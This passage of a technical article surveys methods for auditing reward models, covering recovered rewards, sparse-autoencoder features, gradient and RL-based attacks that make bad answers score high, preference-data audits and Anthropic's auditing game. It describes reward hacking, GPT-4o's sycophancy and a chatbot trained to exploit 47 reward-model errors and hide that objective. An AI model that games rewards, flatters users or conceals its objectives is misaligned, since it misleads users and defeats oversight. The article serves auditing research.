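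### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

An earlier attempt by Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, shows more plainly how loosely behaviour constrains a reward. They used RLHF against a toxicity classifier to train two small Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, for the single goal of producing less toxic text. They then put a new reward head on a frozen language model and trained the head to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with double the penalty for pairs it ranked the wrong way round.

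Measured against human labels, the recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the labels slightly better than the true reward model did, so it learned about toxicity but isn't a faithful copy of that model. The smaller model's recovered reward caught only half of the toxic test sentences and passed 99.2% of the harmless ones, which implies an accuracy of about 75%, below the reported 84%.

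Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of training. For the smaller Pythia model, eight of these reward models classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some gave toxic sentences very low scores, while others gave harmless sentences high scores. The researchers consider this a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But an auditor who wants to know what the company rewarded can't tell from the chatbot's behaviour which version is right.

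*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. The distribution starts wide and narrows over five rounds as the auditor adds pairs of responses. Retraining a model on the average reward after the first round produced reward hacking, with repetitive text that wandered off topic and broke off abruptly. Retraining on the rewards from later rounds avoided this and cut toxicity about as much as retraining on the true reward did.

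This gives an auditor a warning sign, but a narrow distribution can still be wrong. Bou and colleagues consider only rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, so narrowing shows that one such reward fits the data better than the others, and the real reward may not be among them. The method also did less well when the hidden reward was for helpfulness, a vaguer goal. The recovered reward put 73% of pairs in the right order, and moving from a 1-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one barely helped.

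### How real training departs from the formula

All these experiments used one known reward and a known starting model, but commercial chatbots are trained in several stages. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.02 in the pretrained model, 0.1 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 0.2 after reinforcement learning. With β at 0.1, an auditor who has the model from just before reinforcement learning gets the right implicit reward, 0.069. An auditor who has only the pretrained model gets 0.230, because this figure wrongly includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

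The right starting model may well be secret. When it is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest using a model trained on the preferred responses in the preference data, but an outsider doesn't have those responses either.

Training may not use a single starting model or penalty strength. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference model at intervals during training, and notes that other researchers have argued for dropping the penalty altogether, in which case the formula doesn't apply. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting makes the ideal policy in round i the same as if the developer had kept the first reference model and divided β by i. After four rounds, an auditor who used the original β would infer reward gaps four times too large.

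Stopping training early has the opposite effect. If every log ratio has reached only half its ideal size, the inferred gaps are half the true ones. In practice, some behaviours will have moved further than others, so the gaps won't all shrink by the same proportion. In an extreme case, where RLHF had barely changed the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the reward that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered was no better than chance at spotting toxic text.

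A harder problem is that training can spread behaviour that no reward favoured. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and rewarded only the quality of the answer. A trait that happened to go with quality became more common, although it had no effect on the reward. They then trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, again rewarding only correctness. The same statistical relationship between trait and reward closely tracked changes in how far wrong suggestions swayed the model. An auditor who saw a chatbot grow more deferential might therefore wrongly infer that deference had been rewarded.

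In an ideal policy, counterfactual pairs would show whether a trait was rewarded, because adding an unrewarded trait to an answer of the same quality would leave its log ratio unchanged. The test can fail on real networks because they generalise what they learn in one situation to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. Users and staff had noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. An auditor who inferred a reward from ordinary conversations would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins in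 those conversations.

### What outsiders could see in the GPT-4o case

OpenAI's best-known reward failure shows how much explaining such a failure can depend on internal records. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, without prior announcement. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the chatbot's system prompt late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

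The company first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Willison (2025), a software developer outside the company, called that statement "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed.

That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its chatbots with reward signals from several sources, and that the weight given to each affects how the chatbot behaves. The update included newer data, changes to memory, and an added signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed the ratings had probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

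An outsider could have shown that the new version flattered people more than the old one. A contrastive method might also have recovered a reward for agreement, given enough samples from both versions in the few days the update was live. But behaviour reflects only the total reward. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and the others add 0.5, so the total is −0.5. Adding a thumbs-up signal worth 1 point raises the total to +0.5, and so does removing the main signal's penalty. Telling these two changes apart requires the list of signals and their weights before and after the update.

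OpenAI had those records and still described its findings as an early assessment. Its standard tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the chatbot's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway.

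## Inspecting the weights

An auditor who has the weights can split a score into parts, calculate which edits to a response would raise the score, compare the reward model with the language model it came from, and look for traces of the training data. The benefit of these methods over plain querying ranges from large to surprisingly small.

### Splitting a score into features

Reading the weights w in the reward head's formula, r = w · h + b, is not much help by itself, because the individual entries of the hidden state h rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites h in terms that may be easier to read. It learns a dictionary of thousands of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and expresses each hidden state as a sum of a few of them plus a constant vector c:

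h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Researchers call each direction a feature. The number f is the feature's activation, or how strongly it is present in a given response. Training pushes the sum to match h while keeping most activations at zero. Because the head is linear, the auditor can multiply through by w:

r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · c + b

Suppose three features are active in an answer, and the constants at the end add up to 0.2:

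| Feature | Activation f | Head times direction, w · d | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked calculation | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Insult | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Bulleted list | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The total is 1.5. If the reward model's real score is 1.7, the autoencoder leaves 0.2 points unexplained. The list in the answer accounts for 1.2 points, so the auditor would next rewrite the answer as plain prose and check whether the score falls by about 1.2.

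The product w · d is the same for every response, so an auditor can calculate it for the whole dictionary without running any text, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *reward-lens*, which describes a software library for inspecting reward models. Sorting the features by this product gives a list of suspects that nobody had to think of first. (Nadaf lists this ranking as an experiment still to run.)

The formula holds only for the hidden state that enters the head. Later layers can amplify or cancel a feature from a middle layer, and w · d doesn't include their effect. The autoencoder's errors can also change the score. Beigi and colleagues, who applied the same formula to the reward they reconstructed from a chatbot, penalized such errors during training.

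### Features found in reward models

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on hidden states from halfway up a Llama 3 model, removed all the later layers, and attached a reward head directly to the autoencoder's feature activations. They then trained the resulting model, called SARM, on 80,000 public preference pairs. Each SARM score can be fully broken down into contributions from individual features. The head gives positive weights to features labelled "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations", and negative weights to "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice".

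Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control the scores through a single feature. They chose the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight in the head by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts in RewardBench 2 and barely changed for all other responses. In SARM, changing a feature's weight only affects responses in which that feature is active, so the test shows little more than that this feature is active mainly on safe answers.

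Making SARM readable didn't reduce its accuracy. The version with 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an older Skywork model almost twice its size. But SARM is a new reward model. Someone choosing a scorer for their own product could use it, whereas an auditor who rebuilt a developer's reward model this way would be auditing a different model.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model from the hidden states of an unmodified chat model. It selects 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones, measures how far the hidden state points in each feature's direction, and trains a small network on these 256 measurements. With Gemma 2 9B, the reward model picked the preferred response in 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% of pairs on three datasets about safety and truthfulness. When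 random directions replaced the selected ones, it was right in 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% of pairs. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features matter, since 256 arbitrary measurements carry nearly as much information.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, come closer to an audit, because they train the autoencoder on the hidden states of a finished reward model. (They had built the reward model themselves, from Llama 3.2 and about 102,000 safety-related pairs.) For each of 16,384 features, they add up its activations over all the preferred responses (P) and all the rejected ones (R), and calculate

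s = (P − R) / (P + R + C)

where C is the average of P + R over all features and stops rare features from getting extreme values. If P is 300, R is 100 and C is 100, s is 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative values for relevance to safety on a scale of 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 that it rated 5. The ranking needs labelled pairs, but an auditor could use public ones.

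### Testing the labels

The autoencoder outputs each feature as a number without a label, so a language model usually reads the passages that activate the feature most and writes one. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety ratings with people's on 500 random features. More than 80% of the ratings were identical, and none differed by more than 2 points. This is good evidence that GPT-4o reads the passages much as people do, but it doesn't show that the reward model uses a feature in the way its label suggests.

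GPT-4o labelled their top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet its s is +0.59, which by their definition means it is more active in the preferred, safer responses. Perhaps it activates on any mention of harm, including in refusals.

Some of SARM's labels are also imprecise. One of the three passages printed for "ethical considerations" is a stock line inviting further questions, and one for "derogatory and offensive" is advice to live frugally and use aliases. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows a feature that activates on the double asterisks used to mark bold text. GPT-4o mini had described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". An auditor who read only that label would mistake a formatting feature for one about content.

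*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead reserves one feature for each chosen attribute, such as length or confidence, and trains it on controlled rewrites, because a sparse breakdown alone doesn't show which feature stands for which attribute. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but the auditor can no longer find attributes that nobody had named.

### Searching for bad responses that score high

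Gradients make it much cheaper to search for text that fools the reward model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding e. One backward pass through the reward model gives a gradient g for each token in the response, which shows how the score reacts to small changes in that token's embedding. The estimated effect of swapping the token for another is

change in score ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

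For a 200-token response and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a single pass yields estimates for about 25.6 million swaps. With query access, each swap would take its own query. The estimates are rough because a swap is not a small change, so the auditor scores the most promising swaps properly, keeps the best and repeats.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies this technique, known as HotFlip, to reward models. The attack starts from a response that lost its comparison and edits it until it outscores the winner. Each step tries 256 candidates and the search runs for up to 512 steps, so attacking one response can take about 131,000 scorings. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller search budget can make a reward model seem more robust than it is. They also run cruder attacks that need only scores, such as adding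 typos to a good answer or inserting an unrelated sentence. In these attacks, any rise in the score counts as a failure.

The most striking results on large reward models didn't use the target's gradients at all. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target scores high and a second reward model scores low. As long as the target's score R₁ stays above its average for ordinary answers to the prompt, the attacking model earns

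R₁ − λR₂

where R₂ is the second model's score and λ is usually above 1. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models: Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model built on Gemma 2, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models with 70 and 340 billion parameters. Success meant that the target preferred the attacker's response while human or AI judges preferred the other one. Some of the high-scoring responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

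In a controlled experiment, Bukharin and colleagues used Nemotron 70B as the standard of quality and attacked a smaller reward model trained on its labels. They counted an attack as a strict success only if the smaller model scored the response above average and Nemotron scored it about two standard deviations below average. Their method succeeded on all 128 test prompts. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms never succeeded, and ordinary training continued well past its best point succeeded 1.3% of the time.

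This search uses the second reward model's scores to define what counts as bad, so it will miss any flaw that both models share. The search needs only scores, so an auditor could in principle run it against a scoring service. Having the weights mainly saves the auditor from paying for huge numbers of queries and from setting off the provider's detectors.

These searches look for bad answers with high scores. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also look for good answers with low scores. A chatbot trained on the preference data writes a response token by token. At each step, the search considers the chatbot's most probable tokens and picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. Random edits and rewrites based on known attributes did badly at finding this kind of error. Training the chatbot requires the missing preference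 data, although Pathmanathan and Huang say that an existing model steered by the reward model can be used instead.

### Comparing the reward model with its base

Many open reward models start from a published language model, so an auditor can often examine the model before and after reward training. Sun and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on Llama 3.1 8B to reward models built on it. The autoencoders reproduced the hidden states well in the first ten of 32 layers, but the errors grew by orders of magnitude in later layers, which Sun and colleagues think probably reflects the reward training. Most of the formatting features they found were in layers 1 to 3, where the base and reward models are much alike. So the base model probably already represented bold text and lists, and the reward training determined how much they affect the score.

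The auditor can also train a new reward head on the untouched base model and see whether a bias appears there too. Liu, Li and colleagues did something similar for a different purpose when they trained a small scoring network on Gemma's ordinary hidden states. After training on roughly a thousand labelled examples, it picked the preferred response in 90% to 95% of pairs. Much of what a reward model needs is evidently already in the language model, at least when that model has had chat training, as this one had.

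Some of a reward model's biases come from pretraining, so reward models may favour text written by their own base model's family, as language models used as judges can. No published study appears to have measured this in reward models with a linear head.

A fair test of whether a reward model favors answers from its base model's family would need two reward models, because one family's answers may be better. Suppose a Llama-based reward model scores Llama's answers above Gemma's by 0.6 standard deviations, and a Gemma-based one does so by 0.2. Both prefer Llama's answers, so some of the gap may reflect quality. The 0.4 difference between the two gaps could reflect family preference if both reward models were trained on the same preference data. The auditor would need only to know the base models and be able to query the reward models.

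### What the weights reveal about the training data

A membership test asks whether a particular item was in the training data. For preference data, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, describe an earlier method called PREMIA, which compares a chatbot π with its reference model:

π(A) / π_ref(A) − π(B) / π_ref(B)

For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the auditor divides each response's probability after training by its probability before, then subtracts B's ratio from A's. If training doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the result is 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. A pair that wasn't used in training might give 1.2 − 0.9, or 0.3. The auditor must already have the prompt, both responses, and their probabilities from the models before and after training.

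PREMIA tests the chatbot. To test whether the reward model itself trained on certain pairs, the auditor would have to train a comparison reward model on similar data without them. A low loss on a pair is not enough evidence, because an easy pair has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The base model can't serve as the comparison because it has no reward head, so there is no earlier score to subtract.

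Results on a related problem give some idea of what to expect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried to detect whether a prompt had been used in reinforcement learning with answers that a rule can check, mostly in mathematics. They compared how often the model solved the prompt before and after training and how far its behaviour had shifted. This gave an AUROC of about 0.8, though the signal was weak for prompts the model could already solve. The auditor needs the trained model's weights, the model from just before reinforcement learning or something close to it, the answer checker, and labelled samples from the same kind of data. With public samples instead, AUROC could still exceed 0.7. They say the method doesn't extend directly to subjective preferences, so an auditor of a reward model can't assume the same success.

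Even an AUROC of 0.8 is too low to identify individual training pairs. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 candidates, of which 100 were in the training data, and accepts a 1% false alarm rate. If the scores for training pairs and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, the test flags about 13 of the 100 training pairs and 99 of the others. Whole datasets are easier to identify, because comparing 100 pairs from a suspected dataset with 100 similar pairs known to be new would show a clear difference if the dataset had been used. An auditor might therefore establish that a developer used a certain public dataset, but could learn nothing this way about data that only the developer has.

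Recovering unknown training pairs would be far more valuable, but no published attack appears to have done it from a reward model's weights. A reward model outputs only a number, so it can't reproduce its training text as a chatbot sometimes does. The auditor would have to search for candidate text, and the attacks above suggest that high scores are a poor guide to what was in the training data.

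Reconstructing the preference data from the weights is sometimes impossible. When the developer trains only the reward head, as with the GRM model on a frozen Llama 3, the data can affect only about 4,097 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 8 kilobytes, the size of a few pages of text, so they can't contain tens of thousands of conversations. A fully fine-tuned model has enough room in principle, but the auditor still has no method for extracting the text.

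### Misleading features and the cost of checking them

A feature can separate high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones without being the reason for the difference. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's hidden states for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning attempts. A selected subset of features separated the two groups cleanly. But a classifier that used only the words and phrases in the text reached an AUROC of 0.75 on new examples, and three surface cues (length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer) reached 0.70. Of the high-reward attempts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The features mostly marked whether a solution was finished rather than whether its reasoning was good. These features came from a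 language model, but the ranking in *SAFER* also relies on contrasts between better and worse responses, so it could be confounded in the same way.

Nadaf found a similar problem with directions taken from contrasting texts. Adding the confidence direction raised a Skywork model's score, but so did adding the hedging direction, which should be its opposite. The texts may also have differed in some other way.

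An auditor can test whether a component causes a score difference by running the model on the preferred response, replacing that component's output with its output for the rejected response, and measuring how far the score moves. Nadaf compared the results of these swaps with an additive breakdown over 64 components, two for each of 32 layers. If the breakdown identified causes, components with large contributions would also have large effects when swapped. On the Skywork model, the rank correlation between contributions and swap effects averaged −0.26. It averaged −0.03 on ArmoRM, which has no single w because it combines 19 separate scores in proportions that depend on the prompt. Each average covers only three preference pairs.

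In one Skywork pair, the last component contributed 5.6 points, more than any other, yet swapping it did almost nothing. Swapping a component in the first layer moved the score by 30 points. Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning that other components make up for a missing one, but this can't explain the last component's result because nothing comes after it to compensate. The last component may add about the same amount to both responses, so that its 5.6 points don't affect the ranking. The first layer's large effect doesn't show where a bias is either, because every later layer works from its output.

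Swapping is also slow. On one high-end GPU, Nadaf needed about 10 seconds to break down the scores for a pair and about 30 minutes to swap all 64 components, so 200 pairs would take 100 hours. Training an autoencoder for a single layer took 8 to 24 hours. Free autoencoders exist for popular base models, but the ones that Sun and colleagues tried no longer worked well by the layer that feeds the reward head. A person reading an autoencoder's features at one minute each would need about 270 hours for a dictionary of 16,384, so researchers use language models to label the features, although they can't fully trust the labels.

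## What the training data adds

An auditor with the weights can measure how a reward model scores responses, but usually can't tell where a preference came from. If the model scores long answers higher, for example, the annotators may have liked them, the developer may have told the annotators to prefer them, or the base model may have been biased toward them before anyone collected a label. The preference data and the records of how the developer collected it help distinguish these explanations.

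### Questions that need the records

| Question | What would settle it | What an auditor can learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the preferred responses? | Annotator IDs, with details such as country and language | Almost nothing |
| What did the instructions ask for? | The written guidelines and their revisions | Guesses based on the scores |
| How often did annotators disagree? | Every vote on each pair | Little, since a small score gap can mean indifference or a dispute |
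| Which groups and languages are missing? | Counts of prompts and annotators | That the model does badly in some language, but not why |
| Are any pairs planted or mislabelled? | The pairs, their sources and any log of relabelling | Odd scores, if a test happens to trigger them |
| Did test questions leak into training? | A text search of the pairs | A membership test, which is too weak for single pairs |

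The preference pairs alone are not enough for most of what training data can add to an audit. If the developer keeps only the majority label, a pair on which three of five annotators agreed looks the same as one on which all five did. The annotation guidelines can show that an apparent flaw was deliberate. A reward model that penalises medical advice may have learned to do so by accident, or the developer may have told annotators to mark such advice down.

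### Counting what wins

The simplest way to audit preference data is to count how often the preferred response has an attribute that the other one lacks. Suppose the longer response wins 62% of pairs. A reward model that could see only which response was longer would fit the data best by giving the longer one a 62% chance every time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that takes a score advantage of

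ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

Even a gap this small can change a chatbot a great deal if β is low.

The longer response can win most comparisons even when annotators ignore length, so the count doesn't show that they like it. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 pairs, with the longer response more accurate in 700 and less accurate in 300. If annotators ignore length and pick the more accurate response 80% of the time, the longer response wins 560 of the first group and 60 of the second, or 62% overall. A reward model given both attributes would learn an advantage of 1.39 for accuracy and none for length. An auditor can discover this by counting the two groups separately, but someone first has to judge which response in each pair is more accurate.

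*UNMASK* counts many attributes, which can produce false alarms. To limit them, it has a language model write each candidate pattern as a line of code, counts how often the pattern occurs with each label in one part of the data, and keeps the pattern only if the association holds in another part.

### Describing a whole dataset

Auditors can also let the data suggest the attributes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven public preference datasets:

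1. They computed a single embedding for each whole response and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features per dataset and about four active in each pair.
3. GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and described what set the responses apart. A smaller model then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped features whose descriptions didn't match.
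4. They estimated how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The first three steps, which need no labels, reveal what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways in which paired responses differ. If both responses in every pair are polite, the dataset can't show whether annotators prefer politeness. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the datasets can measure different preferences. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses come from one model prompted for four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in substance.

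The fourth step gives the expressed preferences, meaning the features that predict the labels. These are some of the larger ones:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
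| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

Arena's voters and Anthropic's annotators preferred opposite kinds of responses to harmful requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory labels. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that voters had preferred unsafe answers to proper refusals. They then trained a small Llama reward model on Arena data with up to 1,000 of these labels reversed. Its accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its accuracy elsewhere barely changed. This is good evidence that those labels caused the low safety accuracy, and an auditor without the data could not have run the test.

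The sustainability result shows why an auditor should read the pairs as well as the statistics. Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

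Annotator IDs can also reveal minority preferences that pooled labels hide. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

The features capture only some of the preferences in the data. On average, they predicted the preferred response with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. An auditor worried about confident wrong answers would therefore need another method.

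*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses preference labels into written principles, which people can read for signs of bias, and uses language models as annotators to check how well the principles account for the labels. Principles are easier to read than a table of coefficients, but the compression can lose something important. When Movva and colleagues compared the two methods, theirs found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and the written principles missed Arena's preference for unsafe answers. (They were testing a rival to their own method.)

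Both methods involve guessing at the annotators' reasons. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked people directly. Their program uses a language model to list reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. After each choice, it shows the participant what it would infer from that choice, and the participant can correct the inference. In experiments with 899 people on moral dilemmas and films, restricting the preference model to the named dimensions improved its predictions, and the corrections improved them further. The dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

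Some developers already collect annotators' written explanations of their choices, as in part of the Community Alignment dataset. Of the explanations that Movva and colleagues checked, 60% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. An auditor negotiating for access should ask for such explanations along with the labels.

### Tracing a bias to particular pairs

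An auditor who has both the weights and the data can estimate which training pairs produced a bias. The direct method would be to remove a pair, retrain the reward model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for every pair. An influence function estimates the result from gradients:

influence of pair i on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here f is any number computed from the model, such as the difference between its scores on a counterfactual pair. The gradient ∇f describes how f responds to small changes in the parameters, ∇ℓᵢ does the same for the loss on training pair i, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained parameters.

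The length-only model has a single parameter, its advantage of 0.49. With 1,000 pairs, H is 1,000 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 235.6. A pair in which the longer response won has an influence of 0.38 / 235.6, or +0.0016, and a pair in which the shorter response won has an influence of −0.62 / 235.6, or −0.0026. The second is larger in magnitude because the model gave that result a lower probability. Retraining without one of these pairs changes the advantage by almost exactly the pair's influence, with the opposite sign.

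For a reward model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) approximate H and compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds.

They tested the method on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In one experiment they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they reversed 4.2% to favour flattering ones. For f, they used the loss on a validation set of trusted pairs in which the preferred response was concise, or helpful without flattery. A training pair that raises this loss is suspect. The method separated reversed labels from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, while other scoring methods scored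 about 0.6.

Min and colleagues also applied it to the original labels. People who re-examined the 100 most suspicious pairs judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct and called the other 15 ties, so an auditor should review the suspicious pairs instead of deleting them all.

Fifty trusted pairs were enough, but they have to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took the pairs from a different public dataset, AUROC fell to 0.62. The auditor also has to know which bias to look for to choose the pairs. The method has been tried on only two biases in one dataset, and it uses an approximation whose error may grow with model size.

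### The same data, different flaws

Reward models built on different base models can learn different preferences from the same data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares reward models built on Gemma and Llama using 54 questions about the best or worst thing ever. Among the ten highest-scoring one-word answers to the positive questions, the Gemma-based models had on average five words about relationships, such as "love", and none about individual achievement or freedom. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom. The difference also appears between models that one developer trained on the same preference data. It appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models on each base with identical data and settings, and it was hard to remove with more data.

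*UNMASK* found a similar difference between two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, words such as "never" are associated with contradiction. The researchers edited out each suspicious pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the model's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not use the contradiction patterns that BERT did. An auditor who had read only the data would have concluded that both models relied on all ten.

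### The auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of what auditors can do with more access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a chatbot with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

Marks and colleagues began by inventing 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, or penalising advice to see a doctor. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, such as blog posts, paper abstracts and company memos, that described these errors as real and credited their discovery to a fictional Oxford study. Next they trained the chatbot to exploit 47 of the errors, using example answers and then reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that made those mistakes. The chatbot began to exploit the other five as well, although nothing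 in this stage had rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new errors that it read about during a conversation. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. They also trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

The teams knew nothing about the objective. They had about a day to explore freely and up to two more to explain one odd behaviour, the chatbot's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them.

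Teams 1, 2 and 3 received the weights and three sets of training data. The largest held 4.5 million sequences of ordinary pretraining text, with the synthetic documents mixed in at a rate of one in 10,000. The second held about 70,000 example conversations, and the third held about 10,000 high-scoring answers from reinforcement learning. Team 4 could only send messages to the chatbot.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Result |
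|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | Found the documents through a sparse feature |
| 2 | Weights and data | 31 | Found them through odd behaviours, then a sparse feature |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Found them by searching the data |
| 4 | Messages only | Over 70 | Did not find the objective |

One researcher in New York solved the problem for Team 1 before most colleagues in California had woken up. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated. One of these features was also active on the synthetic documents. Anthropic then split the original team in two so the others could continue without knowing the answer.

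Team 2 first listed the chatbot's strange habits and found a feature that was active whenever the chatbot showed one of them. Similar features led the team to 44 example conversations in which Anthropic had accidentally left tags that mark the chatbot's hidden notes. Starting the chatbot's reply with one of these tags exposed more habits. A prompt listing all the habits then activated a feature for reward-model errors.

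Team 3 had the chatbot's weights but interacted with it only through conversation, which included writing the beginning of its replies. When they began a reply with a line about what it should remember not to mention, some of the continuations named reward models and an Oxford study. Searching the training data for those terms would have found the documents immediately, but the team found them slightly sooner by searching for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional name that happened to appear in both the documents and an answer from reinforcement learning.

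Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. At one point the chatbot rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but the team never connected this with reward models. They also couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that Anthropic had trained each habit directly. Looking at the training conversations might have allowed them to rule it out.

Anthropic wrote in a blog post about the game that data access "proved crucial", but advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. That caution is justified because Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data, and no team had only one of them, so we can't tell from the game how much each one helped. The teams also differed in size and background, and Team 4's researchers came from outside Anthropic.

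Team 3 won without using the weights, which suggests that the data mattered more. A later check supports this. Marks and colleagues used Team 1's sentence as a query in an ordinary search by meaning, which didn't use the audited model, and one of the synthetic documents was the 20th closest result. But the search worked partly because the query and the documents both discuss misbehaving AI. When the query was a recipe containing chocolate, the search found no synthetic documents, while the model's features still pointed to them.

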